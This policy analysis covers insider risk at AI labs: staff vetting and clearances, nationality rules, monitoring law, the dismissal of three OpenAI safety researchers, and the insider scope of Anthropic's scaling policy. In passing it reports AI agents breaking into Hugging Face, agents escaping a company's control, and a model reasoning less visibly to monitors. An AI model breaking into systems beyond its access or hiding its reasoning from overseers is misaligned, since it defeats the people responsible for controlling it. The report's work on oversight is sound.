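Formally adopting both kinds of control doesn't guarantee that either works. Harold Martin, an IT specialist who worked for several US agencies through a contractor, had access to highly classified information and kept some of it on paper and storage devices at his home and in his car. An AI lab that adopts government vetting should keep its other controls. Giving administrators standing access to weights because they passed an investigation would recreate the conditions in which Snowden worked.

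### The case for government-standard vetting

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues increase the demands on staff in steps. At ISL3, a lab can screen new hires through a commercial or government service. At ISL4, staff need approval for foreign travel, especially to high-risk places, and those with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The lab reviews publications that touch on sensitive work, and employees can connect remotely only from approved fixed locations.

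At ISL5, only people cleared under a single country's system can access certain insights, and foreign nationals have no routine access. A lab with research teams in San Francisco and London would have to restrict each of these insights to staff cleared by one country. Staff can no longer work on insights remotely, and some may have to live on or beside the site. The study's summary mentions "government-standard personnel vetting" at ISL4 or ISL5, but its detailed measures require clearances, or an equivalent check, only at ISL5.

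These measures mainly guard against operatives whom a foreign state has trained and planted. Compartments limit how much an operative can reach, while vetting aims to keep operatives out altogether. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call cleared staff a "more direct (though still imperfect) defense". An operative with a carefully prepared past may still pass the investigation.

Employees' reports of their personal relationships can reveal a danger that credit and criminal records would not. According to Mint, OpenAI has presented its staff with a scenario in which a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. In such a case, the lab depends on the employee noticing and telling someone.

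In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also worked on both RAND studies, argues for government involvement on economic grounds, because a company suffers only part of the harm when someone compromises its AI system. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits don't fall in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind rivals that don't. These are good reasons for a common requirement, but the government could set one and still leave companies to carry out the checks.

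Nevo proposes that CISA and DCSA develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems that balances security against the speed of hiring. He acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law, and cites Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. Under those rules, private companies that run nuclear plants must check a worker's criminal history and arrange a psychological assessment before letting the worker enter protected areas unescorted.

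A new process would be necessary because clearances exist to protect classified information. Model weights are normally not classified, so a lab can't sponsor its storage administrators for clearances just because they handle weights. Nevo separately wants faster clearances for key people in the industry, so that intelligence agencies can share classified warnings with them. Those clearances wouldn't control access to a lab's own secrets.

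Nevo's personnel plan also covers access controls. He wants CISA to help companies harden every route to the weights, including the ones insiders use, so that nobody acting alone can copy or alter them. Government testers would try to break in using an insider's credentials. The plan is part of a two- to three-year sprint and is meant to have the tools ready in case the country needs them. He leaves open whether companies would have to use them.

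In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

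Informal government advice to a lab about an applicant could leave that person worse off than a formal clearance process would. An applicant rejected on that advice might get neither written reasons nor a hearing, and might never learn that the government was involved. Any vetting service for labs should therefore include its own appeal process.

### What a citizenship rule would cost

Foreign researchers are the main difficulty with using clearances at AI labs. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The estimate includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent. The companies don't publish their own figures.

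China is the largest source of this talent. According to the same article, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had studied there as undergraduates, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Mint reports that some Trump administration officials regard Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. Ding, a Chinese employee, was convicted of stealing secrets, but one case is no basis for estimating how many others would do the same.

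Suppose the example lab employs 200 foreign researchers and that one in every 1,000 such people is a planted operative (an invented rate). Barring all 200 would have an 18 percent chance of removing at least one operative, and would remove about 200 honest researchers. A foreign service could then recruit an American citizen who is short of money. The departing researchers would also remember what they had worked on, and China actively recruits AI researchers, so a ban could cause some of the leaks of insights it aims to prevent.

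Anthropic was briefly subject to a nationality rule in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to the letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers and for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but Just Security warns that it could do the same to another model or company.

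#### Vetting by what a person can reach

Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to the access a job requires. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their ties to certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests and ongoing contact with officials. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

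This is more sensible than a rule based on passports, because a person's contacts and conduct are better evidence of risk than nationality. It would also give the lab a reason to reduce the number of people who can reach weights. If the example lab cut its 120 administrators to 30, it would need only 30 of the most intrusive investigations. The lab should ask the same questions of citizens who want the same access.

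### Delay and political influence

The clearance system could probably absorb AI lab staff, since 10,000 more people would add only about 1 percent to the Defense Department's main caseload of fiscal 2021. The wait for each person is a bigger obstacle. A Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, and a lab may release several models in that time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that expect to need cleared staff to start planning years ahead, which is difficult when nobody knows which techniques will matter by then.

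The experts consulted disagreed about whether a given company's insights are valuable enough to justify the most disruptive measures, and a security study can't settle that. Both those who stressed security and those who stressed the disruption mostly accepted that the threat was real and that the disruption would be considerable.

Government vetting would also give officials a say in who may do AI research. A hostile administration could delay the clearances of one company's staff, or treat a researcher's political statements as a sign of unreliability. A researcher who was denied a clearance would have little recourse outside the agency that denied it.

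The government's power over AI companies is already raising concerns. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump has taken control of the release of powerful models, including who gets early access, without explicit authority from Congress. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre, an independent division, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre appears to succeed one that Nevo wants to help write the access guidelines. Both sources suggest that a vetting body would need legal protection for its independence, though neither describes political interference in the vetting of researchers.

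Leaving vetting entirely to companies creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. A manager can call a critic a security risk and remove their access, and the critic can't ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Government vetting would be more dangerous in one respect, because a refusal could shut someone out of every major lab.

### Where US policy stands

The most direct government step towards vetting lab staff is one sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June. He told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships by 3 October with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. The memorandum doesn't specify which staff the government would vet, what it would check, who would see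 the results or how anyone could appeal.

Help with vetting is voluntary, and the memorandum attaches no penalty to declining it. But the same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, so a lab with large government contracts could reasonably worry about how officials would take a refusal.

Officials had also considered a much harsher rule that would have barred foreign employees from frontier models at US labs, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. After companies objected, officials left the idea out of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order instead calls for a voluntary framework under which developers deal with the government before releasing advanced models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

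Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The guidance could recommend vetting, but companies could ignore it.

Other proposals concern the Energy Department's national laboratories, which are government facilities. A bill introduced in the House on 13 August 2026 would stop them from admitting certain foreign nationals, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). Senators had already complained to the energy secretary about Chinese citizens at the laboratories. New Kerala (2026), relaying the Epoch Times, reports that about 3,200 received "clearance" to work there in fiscal 2024. "Clearance" here presumably means permission to work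 on site, since security clearances are normally for US citizens. If Congress restricted foreign researchers at government laboratories, it might later consider similar rules for companies.

The voluntary White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026 focuses on model behaviour. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the milestones that the companies and officials agreed at a later meeting. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones covers staff vetting.

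None of these measures requires an AI company to obtain security clearances for its staff. The December 2025 law that followed the digital escort affair restricts who may work on Pentagon cloud systems, but it doesn't cover a lab's own research.

### One hire under both systems

Suppose the example lab wants to hire Dr. Zhou, a Chinese citizen who lives in California and has the right to work in the United States. She is one of the few people who know how to fix a fault in the software that loads model weights onto chips. The lab needs her working on that system within 30 days.

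#### Through company controls

In the first week, the lab makes a conditional offer, confirms Dr. Zhou's identity and degrees, and checks her name against the government's restricted lists. Its lawyers also have to check whether the system contains technology that needs a licence for China, because US export rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. If it does, the lab must apply for a licence for her individually and keep her away from that technology until the licence arrives, which could easily take longer than the month.

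Suppose the lawyers find that no licence is necessary. In the second week, security staff talk to her former colleagues and interview her about outside business, research funding and foreign contacts. They ask everyone who wants access to the critical tier the same questions. If she leaves out a payment from a Chinese company, they will probably not find out.

In the third week, she starts on a copy of the system that holds random numbers in place of the real weights. The copy may well show the same fault, and it is worthless to a thief. She works with the real system only in the fourth week, through five recorded two-hour access grants. A second engineer must approve each one, and the lab limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second. If she spent all ten hours copying, she could take only about 45 gigabytes, or 2 percent of the two-terabyte model.

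Dr. Zhou would still learn how the system works, and no traffic limit can prevent that. The lab should keep her out of compartments that the repair doesn't involve. It should also exclude her from tests designed to draw out weapons information, because the government's arms-export policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

#### Through a government clearance

Dr. Zhou can't get an ordinary clearance, regardless of her conduct, because she isn't a citizen. The government can grant foreign nationals with rare skills limited access to classified information, but only up to Secret and only in unusual cases. If she became a permanent resident, she would no longer count as a foreign person under the export rules, but she would still need citizenship for a clearance.

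If she were an American citizen and the lab could sponsor her, she might complete the questionnaire in the first ten days, but by day 30 she would have an interim clearance at best. The interviews with people who know her and the deeper search of her finances and foreign ties would come months later, so on the day she was needed, the government might know little more about her than the lab did.

The lab should hire Dr. Zhou on the limited terms above. An undeclared foreign payment is more dangerous if she has broad access for years than if she has ten hours of recorded access over a slow connection. If she later needs to read the weights freely, a deeper investigation would be worth waiting for, and the lab could ask for one if the government's promised help with vetting covers foreign nationals. If it doesn't, the lab should keep her access narrow.

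### Extending insider-risk programmes to AI models

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to apply its insider-risk programmes to AI models that it deploys in sensitive settings. Many current rules define an insider as a person. Under the proposal, agencies would test each model in realistic conditions before giving it access, monitor it continuously, and specify in advance which behaviour would lead them to withdraw access. Monitoring and access limits transfer easily from people to models, but testing would have to replace the background investigation, because a model has no debts to check or former neighbours to interview. The evidence that models would misuse their access comes mostly from experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in real use.

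## Employee rights, research openness and dissent

Monitoring software can show that someone copied a document, but not why. Suppose an engineer at the example lab stays late, opens 60 safety test results from a project she doesn't work on and saves them in one folder. The software would raise the same alert whether she planned to sell the files, needed them for a summary her manager wanted by Monday, or believed the lab was hiding a dangerous result and intended to show them to the state attorney general.

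The detector described earlier would flag about 30 honest employees and 2.7 of the lab's three malicious ones. If ten more employees a year (an invented figure) collected documents to report a danger, and the software flagged them at the same rate as thieves, it would flag nine of them. Investigators would then identify about three people reporting a danger for every thief.

Access tiers can also hide a problem from people who would have recognised it, and an access list makes it easier to identify whoever reported it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for whistleblower protection at ISL2 but broad insider-risk surveillance, including of staff communications, only at ISL4. If a lab adopts the measures in that order, its staff will have a safe way to report dangers before it starts monitoring their messages.

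### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

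All three also wanted companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak.

According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats with him. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and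 METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. He denies leaking anything. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

#### OpenAI's stated reason

OpenAI said publicly that the three employees it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, 2026). The company also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

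#### The researchers' account

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He had used Signal as well as OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood.

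Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the inbox. The company later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

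#### What neither side has made public

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, which policies they broke or who received anything. All three say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. Their letter also mentions rumours about a board-level memo, an allegation they say OpenAI never put to them.

The researchers' account has gaps too. Their letter does not name the senior people who supported Balesni's outside work or include the messages in dispute, some of which may no longer exist. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

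In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi acknowledges that a company may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. He also recalls that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that the company told him exactly which action he was fired for, and that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document. The blogger thinks giving that reason made OpenAI look worse. That could explain its silence in 2026, but a company with a weak case would also have reason to stay silent.

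#### Later developments

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems.

It is less clear how freely staff can talk to those assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors have no access to Slack. All three researchers consider these terms a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Wang also said she worried that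 staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Anthropic reached its own agreement with METR in October and told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, the kind of information OpenAI suspected had leaked. An employee at either company could reasonably be cautious about discussing architectures, but Anthropic's staff have the exception in writing.

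### Which reports the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. That probably includes safety researchers, but it may exclude contractors and engineers who happen to see something alarming.

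The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety groups.

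SB 53 would not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, even if they described a real danger, but it might protect concerns raised inside the company. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says he had been warning for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. If he could show that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

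Two older laws cover more people. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a public agency or a manager. It doesn't protect employees who report legal conduct only because they think it is dangerous, and employers can still act against those who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity doesn't prevent an employer from firing them.

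The request to unlock phones raises a separate issue under Section 980 of the Labor Code, which generally forbids employers from asking for access to personal social media. The section defines social media broadly enough to include text messages. It makes an exception for material reasonably relevant to an investigation of misconduct, but the employer may use that material only for the investigation. It is debatable how much of a personal phone an employer may inspect under this exception.

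SB 53 allows staff to report to California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the company lost control of its agents in some incidents and withheld the details. The case relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. If a company withholds such details, its employees may be the only people who can provide them.

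### Limits on choosing and watching staff by origin

US law treats citizenship and national origin separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, and protects visa holders as well as citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss. This ban protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas.

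Suppose a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa and a US citizen born in China both apply for engineering jobs at the example lab. The visa holder can't bring a claim under the Immigration and Nationality Act's ban on citizenship discrimination, but either applicant can bring one under Title VII if the lab rejects them for their Chinese origin. The immigration act allows a citizenship requirement only when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract imposes it, so the lab can't require citizenship just because it believes citizens are safer.

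Monitoring can discriminate by national origin even when the detector doesn't use origin as an input. Suppose the detector adds points for foreign travel, and half of the 30 honest people it flags each year are among the lab's 200 foreign researchers. An honest foreign researcher then has a 7.5 percent chance of a false alert each year, compared with about 0.5 percent for everyone else. Title VII also prohibits practices with an unequal effect, unless the employer can show they are job-related and necessary to the business. The lab should compare false-alert rates between the two groups before it uses the score against anyone.

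### European rules on monitoring

A lab with an office in the European Union must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers applicants and contractors as well as employees. Britain kept very similar rules when it left the EU. The regulation requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data and restricts reusing the data for incompatible purposes. If the example lab records sessions to detect the theft of weights, it can't simply pass the recordings to managers who want to know how quickly people work.

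The lab must also collect no more data than it needs, tell people what it collects and why, and decide how long to keep the data. If monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the lab must assess that risk before it starts. Asking staff for consent rarely solves the problem, since few people feel free to refuse their employer.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain as well as the EU's members, set out how to judge whether monitoring employees is proportionate. A company had dismissed an engineer after reading messages he sent from a work account, some of them to his fiancée and brother. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. It said national courts should consider whether employees were notified, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method existed, what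 consequences followed and what safeguards applied.

Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket that had lost a lot of stock and suspected several of its staff. The cameras ran for ten days in an area open to the public. By analogy, a lab might be able to justify secretly monitoring one suspected engineer's access to weights for a couple of weeks, but it would struggle to justify secretly reading every researcher's messages for a year.

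Staff in California have weaker rights, but since 2023 the state's consumer privacy law has required large companies to tell employees what personal information they collect and why.

### What monitoring does to staff

In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar published a meta-analysis of research on electronic monitoring at work. They reported results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

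| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | 0.09 |

Monitored workers performed no better on average and were slightly more stressed. The stress correlation of 0.11 is small, with monitoring accounting for only about 1 percent (0.11 squared) of the variation between people. The last row matters most for insider risk because it suggests that monitoring is associated with slightly more misconduct. Some of that may be because employers monitor workplaces where they already have trouble.

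Another meta-analysis, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023), also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Employees had more positive attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive.

These findings apply only loosely to AI labs. Much of the research concerns employers who measure how well people work, often at routine tasks, while a lab records administrators to protect model weights. Stopping one theft could justify the recording even if it didn't improve anyone's output. The results are more relevant to a lab that monitors all its researchers all day, and those researchers can easily find another job.

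Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has examined whether treating employees well reduces insider risk. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues studied a few incidents and surveyed organisations that run insider-threat programmes. Organisations whose staff felt more supported tended to report less insider misbehaviour. The survey was small and exploratory, and it can't establish that support reduced misbehaviour, since an organisation with few incidents may find it easier to trust its staff.

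Supporting employees might dissuade a disgruntled engineer from taking files, but it would not stop a hijacked account or an operative planted by a foreign state. Still, it costs little, and a lab can provide it without giving up any other control.

### The cost to research speed

Sella Nevo sees competition between labs as a reason for government to step in on security. Some people argue that competition rules out strong security, because a lab that slows its research to protect it will lose to one that doesn't. If every leading lab had to meet the same requirement, none would lose ground to the others by complying, although foreign rivals might still gain. Theft of a lab's best techniques also harms its competitive position, because it loses whatever lead they gave it.

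No lab seems to have published a measurement of how much these controls slow its research, but the example lab allows a rough estimate. Its 400 researchers work about 64,000 hours a month and would spend 800 of those hours, or 1.25 percent, writing summaries for other compartments. If each researcher also loses an hour a week waiting for access, that adds 2.5 percent. Losing 3.75 percent of its research time would put the lab about two weeks behind after a year.

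Suppose the lab is six months ahead of a rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. Controls that set the lab back two weeks are worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 7.5 percentage points (0.45 months ÷ 6). The chance of one particular insight leaking fell from 33 to 6 percent with ten compartments, so they would be worth the delay if the lead depended on that insight. If the lead depended instead on many small improvements spread across the lab, the benefit would be much harder to estimate.

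Counting hours leaves out the ideas that never arise because two teams didn't speak. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross, provides evidence of this kind of loss. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also reduced follow-on invention, and affected firms moved their patenting into other fields. Compartments are less restrictive because colleagues can still ask for a summary, but they also make it harder for teams to build on each other's work.

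Fear can also slow research. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect, but researchers who don't know which conversations are allowed may well avoid them all.

### Designs that reduce the harm

#### Recording less

The example lab's staff work 120,000 hours a week, but only about 20 of those hours involve privileged work on weights. Recording only those sessions protects the most valuable files and leaves nearly everyone unrecorded. However, this approach would not have recorded Linwei Ding, who copied documents he could open in his ordinary work. To detect copying like his, the lab can keep basic logs of file access, and record someone's ordinary work only when it has a specific reason to suspect them.

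#### Releasing recordings with two signatures

An investigator who wants a recording should need approval from someone outside the security team, such as a privacy officer. The request should name the person, the dates and the suspected act, and the system should release only the matching sessions. This makes it harder for a manager to search months of footage for something to use against a critic. As with access requests, this safeguard fails if the approver grants every request without reading it, so the lab should track how many requests the approver refuses.

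#### A reporting channel that security staff can't read

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The developers must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The example lab should open its channel to all staff and contractors and send reports to a board committee or an outside law firm.

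Promising anonymity isn't enough if the lab's logs can identify who filed a report. An employee who files one from a work laptop leaves a record of the connection, so the reporting channel should also work from a personal device. The contents of a report can also identify its author. If only four people opened a test result that week, a report that quotes it narrows the search to those four. Whoever receives a report should therefore remove such details before anyone else reads it, and security staff should need the committee's permission to search the access logs for a reporter.

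#### Rules for talking to outsiders

Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A lab could list approved organisations, off-limits topics and a messaging system that keeps a record. In a dispute like the one over METR, that record could show whether a researcher had shared a secret, which would protect both the lab and a researcher who hadn't. Reports to the authorities must remain exempt from these rules, because the law allows them without the company's permission.

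Expiring access protects employees in a similar way. If Wang's access to the executive's inbox had been set to expire after 90 days unless someone renewed it, it would have ended long before September.

#### Written reasons and an appeal

People refused a US security clearance can get written reasons and ask for a review. A lab could similarly give employees written notice and a chance to reply before dismissing them for mishandling information. The notice should identify the policy, the information and the approximate date, in general terms if the details are secret. A reviewer who took no part in the investigation should hear the reply. If the employee has recently raised a safety concern, the reviewer should come from outside management and check whether the lab has punished the same conduct by employees who had not raised concerns.

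A real thief could copy more during an appeal, so the lab can suspend the employee's access on the first day and continue to pay them until the appeal is over. A wrongly accused researcher would then lose a few weeks of work.

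## What AI companies say they do, and what can be checked

Outsiders know about AI companies' insider controls mainly from what the companies publish, and the companies have reasons to publish little. A detailed account of who can access the model weights would help thieves as well as customers worried about security. Most of what the companies publish is in safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

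### Anthropic

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the example lab set such a limit at ten megabits per second, copying its two-terabyte model would take about 18 days.

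In 2023 Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt a form of just-in-time access, in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and staff ask a coworker for temporary access, giving a business reason. The recommendation did not describe Anthropic's own systems, and the wording of its 2025 policy suggests that some permanent access remained there.

#### Basic and sophisticated insiders

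Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. Basic insiders have no access and can't request it, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders, but sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state are out of scope.

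The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it describes a person's access, not their skill. An unskilled storage administrator counts as sophisticated, while a

highly skilled thief in the sales department counts as basic. At the example lab, the 120 administrators would be sophisticated insiders and the other 2,880 staff would be basic. Moving all 120 from standing to just-in-time access wouldn't change that, since they could still request access. The lab could shrink the excluded group only by making fewer people eligible for access.

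Anthropic's controls still apply to the people it leaves out of scope. Two-party authorisation mainly restricts staff who can reach the weights, and the transfer limits slow them down too, though Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures would stop them. That is more honest than an unrealistic promise, but the company made the exclusion only eight days before announcing that ASL-3 was in effect. It may have realised that it couldn't meet the earlier wording, but no public evidence confirms or rules this out.

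#### The dispute over cloud staff

Claude also runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that this probably puts Anthropic in breach of its policy, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. He sees no reason to exempt teams at the three cloud companies. With a senior executive's support, such a team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine it controlled. It could then extract the weights from that machine's memory.

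Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and has made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario had been out of scope since the May update. Citing CISA's definition of an insider, he reads the term to include cloud employees with access. The two replies are compatible if Anthropic requires the same controls everywhere but doesn't claim they would stop a cloud company's own staff.

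They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading included 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers he had asked assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders. Habryka objected that the policy refers to access to systems that process weights, which is broader. For example, a technician who can open a server rack has such access without being authorised to read what is on the machine.

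Karnofsky's use of "insider" matches CISA's, which covers vendors and repair technicians. But the policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers it considers, so others understandably read it more narrowly. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

Habryka's scenario is unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, and Karnofsky doubted that they have teams for stealing from partners. A single technician who steals for money, or whose account someone hijacks, seems a more realistic danger. If cloud staff count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 does not cover a dishonest technician either.

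#### Version 3 and later

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund report that the new version commits Anthropic to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. RAND's Security Level 4, meant to stop state-backed thieves, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 3.0 also drops the implied commitment in earlier versions to pause development if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place. Failing to reach a higher security level would therefore damage the company's reputation but wouldn't oblige it to pause.

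The new policy adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This could serve some of the purposes of session recording, but it needn't involve recording every privileged session.

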